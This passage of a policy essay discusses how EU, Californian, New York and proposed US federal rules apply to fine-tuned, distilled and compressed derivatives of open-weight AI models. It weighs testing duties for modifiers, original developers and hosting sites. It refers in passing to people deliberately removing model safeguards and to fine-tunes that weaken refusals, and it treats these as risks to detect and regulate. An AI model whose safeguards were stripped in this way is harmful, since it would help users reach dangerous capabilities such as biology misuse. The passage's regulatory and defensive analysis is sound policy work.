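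The Code also requires someone inside the company to be responsible for the results. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Providers must give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. An outside modifier below the one-third limit doesn't have to make equivalent arrangements.

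Some open models that deserve testing may fall outside these duties. If gpt-oss-120b was trained on Nvidia H100 chips running at half their maximum speed, an assumption the guidelines use for another model, its training took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. That is well below 10^25, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, although any private synthetic training text would add to the total. OpenAI still considered the model's biology capabilities worth a worst-case test.

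The Commission gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. The AI Office also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. That channel could alert the Office to a dangerous flaw in an original model, but someone who removes safeguards on purpose is unlikely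 to use it.

The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model, but recalling an open model would affect only the official download and future versions.

### Derivatives in American law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The total includes computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A covered developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. But the law applies only to developers who use, or intend to use, that much computing themselves, so it does not cover someone who fine-tunes another company's model with a small amount of computing.

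The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated distillation differently. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. It would have applied to a large company's expensive distilled models but not to cheap ones, and it had no similar rule for small fine-tunes. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the final requirements may differ from the June text.

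In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of their models' actions. Evaluators inside a company can't inspect what other people later do with its published weights. An approval rule would cover an altered copy only if the law treated that copy as a new model.

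### Objections to testing every derivative

The most obvious obstacle to testing every derivative is their number. At a hypothetical $10,000 per test, testing all the derivatives that Xu and colleagues traced on Hugging Face would cost about $1.3 billion. Many would be compressed copies or versions adapted for ordinary tasks, and testing them would find little.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that regulation can also burden smaller companies disproportionately and discourage useful work. Modifiers may lack the information about the original model needed to find and fix problems. A small company that adapts a model for customer service is unlikely to have specialists in biological weapons.

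The people most likely to create a dangerous version are the hardest to regulate. Most of the accounts in 10a Labs' count had published only one altered model. An account name may not identify its owner, who may live outside the EU. The AI Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares one for free might not be covered even after using enough computing to exceed the one-third threshold.

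These are good reasons not to demand a full tampering test for every derivative, but they don't rule out simpler checks. A company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals has good reason to want to know. It could put a few hundred harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers, without having to measure how dangerous the model could be at worst. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and this comparison would be a suitable part of it.

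### Duties for original developers and hosting sites

Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to make original developers responsible for reducing the risks from later modifications. Original developers are far fewer than the people who modify their models, and they generally have more money and expertise. One careful test before release can cover thousands of predictable fine-tunes.

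This approach has limits because an original developer can't foresee every change, particularly one made with specialised data or a large budget. If the developer's safeguards fail, a regulator with no authority over modifiers can't intervene directly. Strict liability for everything others do might also lead developers to keep useful models closed. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest that governments watch the market and prepare targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

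Those duties would have to depend on more than the amount of computing used. A rule could, for example, cover anyone who trains a highly capable model on hazardous biology, or anyone who advertises a version with its safeguards removed. Either rule would cover some changes that need very little computing. The advertising rule would be easier to enforce because the advertisements are public, although uploaders could change their descriptions to avoid it.

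Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider, so hosting the file does not make the site responsible for testing it. Lawmakers could still give hosting sites narrower duties, such as making uploaders name the original model and declare whether they removed safeguards, similar to the mandatory declarations that Xu and colleagues simulated.

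A site could also run a short automated test on popular uploads. A few accounts produce many of the compressed copies, so checking those accounts first would cover much of the redistribution. The same methods would help identify altered models that security researchers use legitimately, and the site could restrict those models to approved users instead of deleting them.
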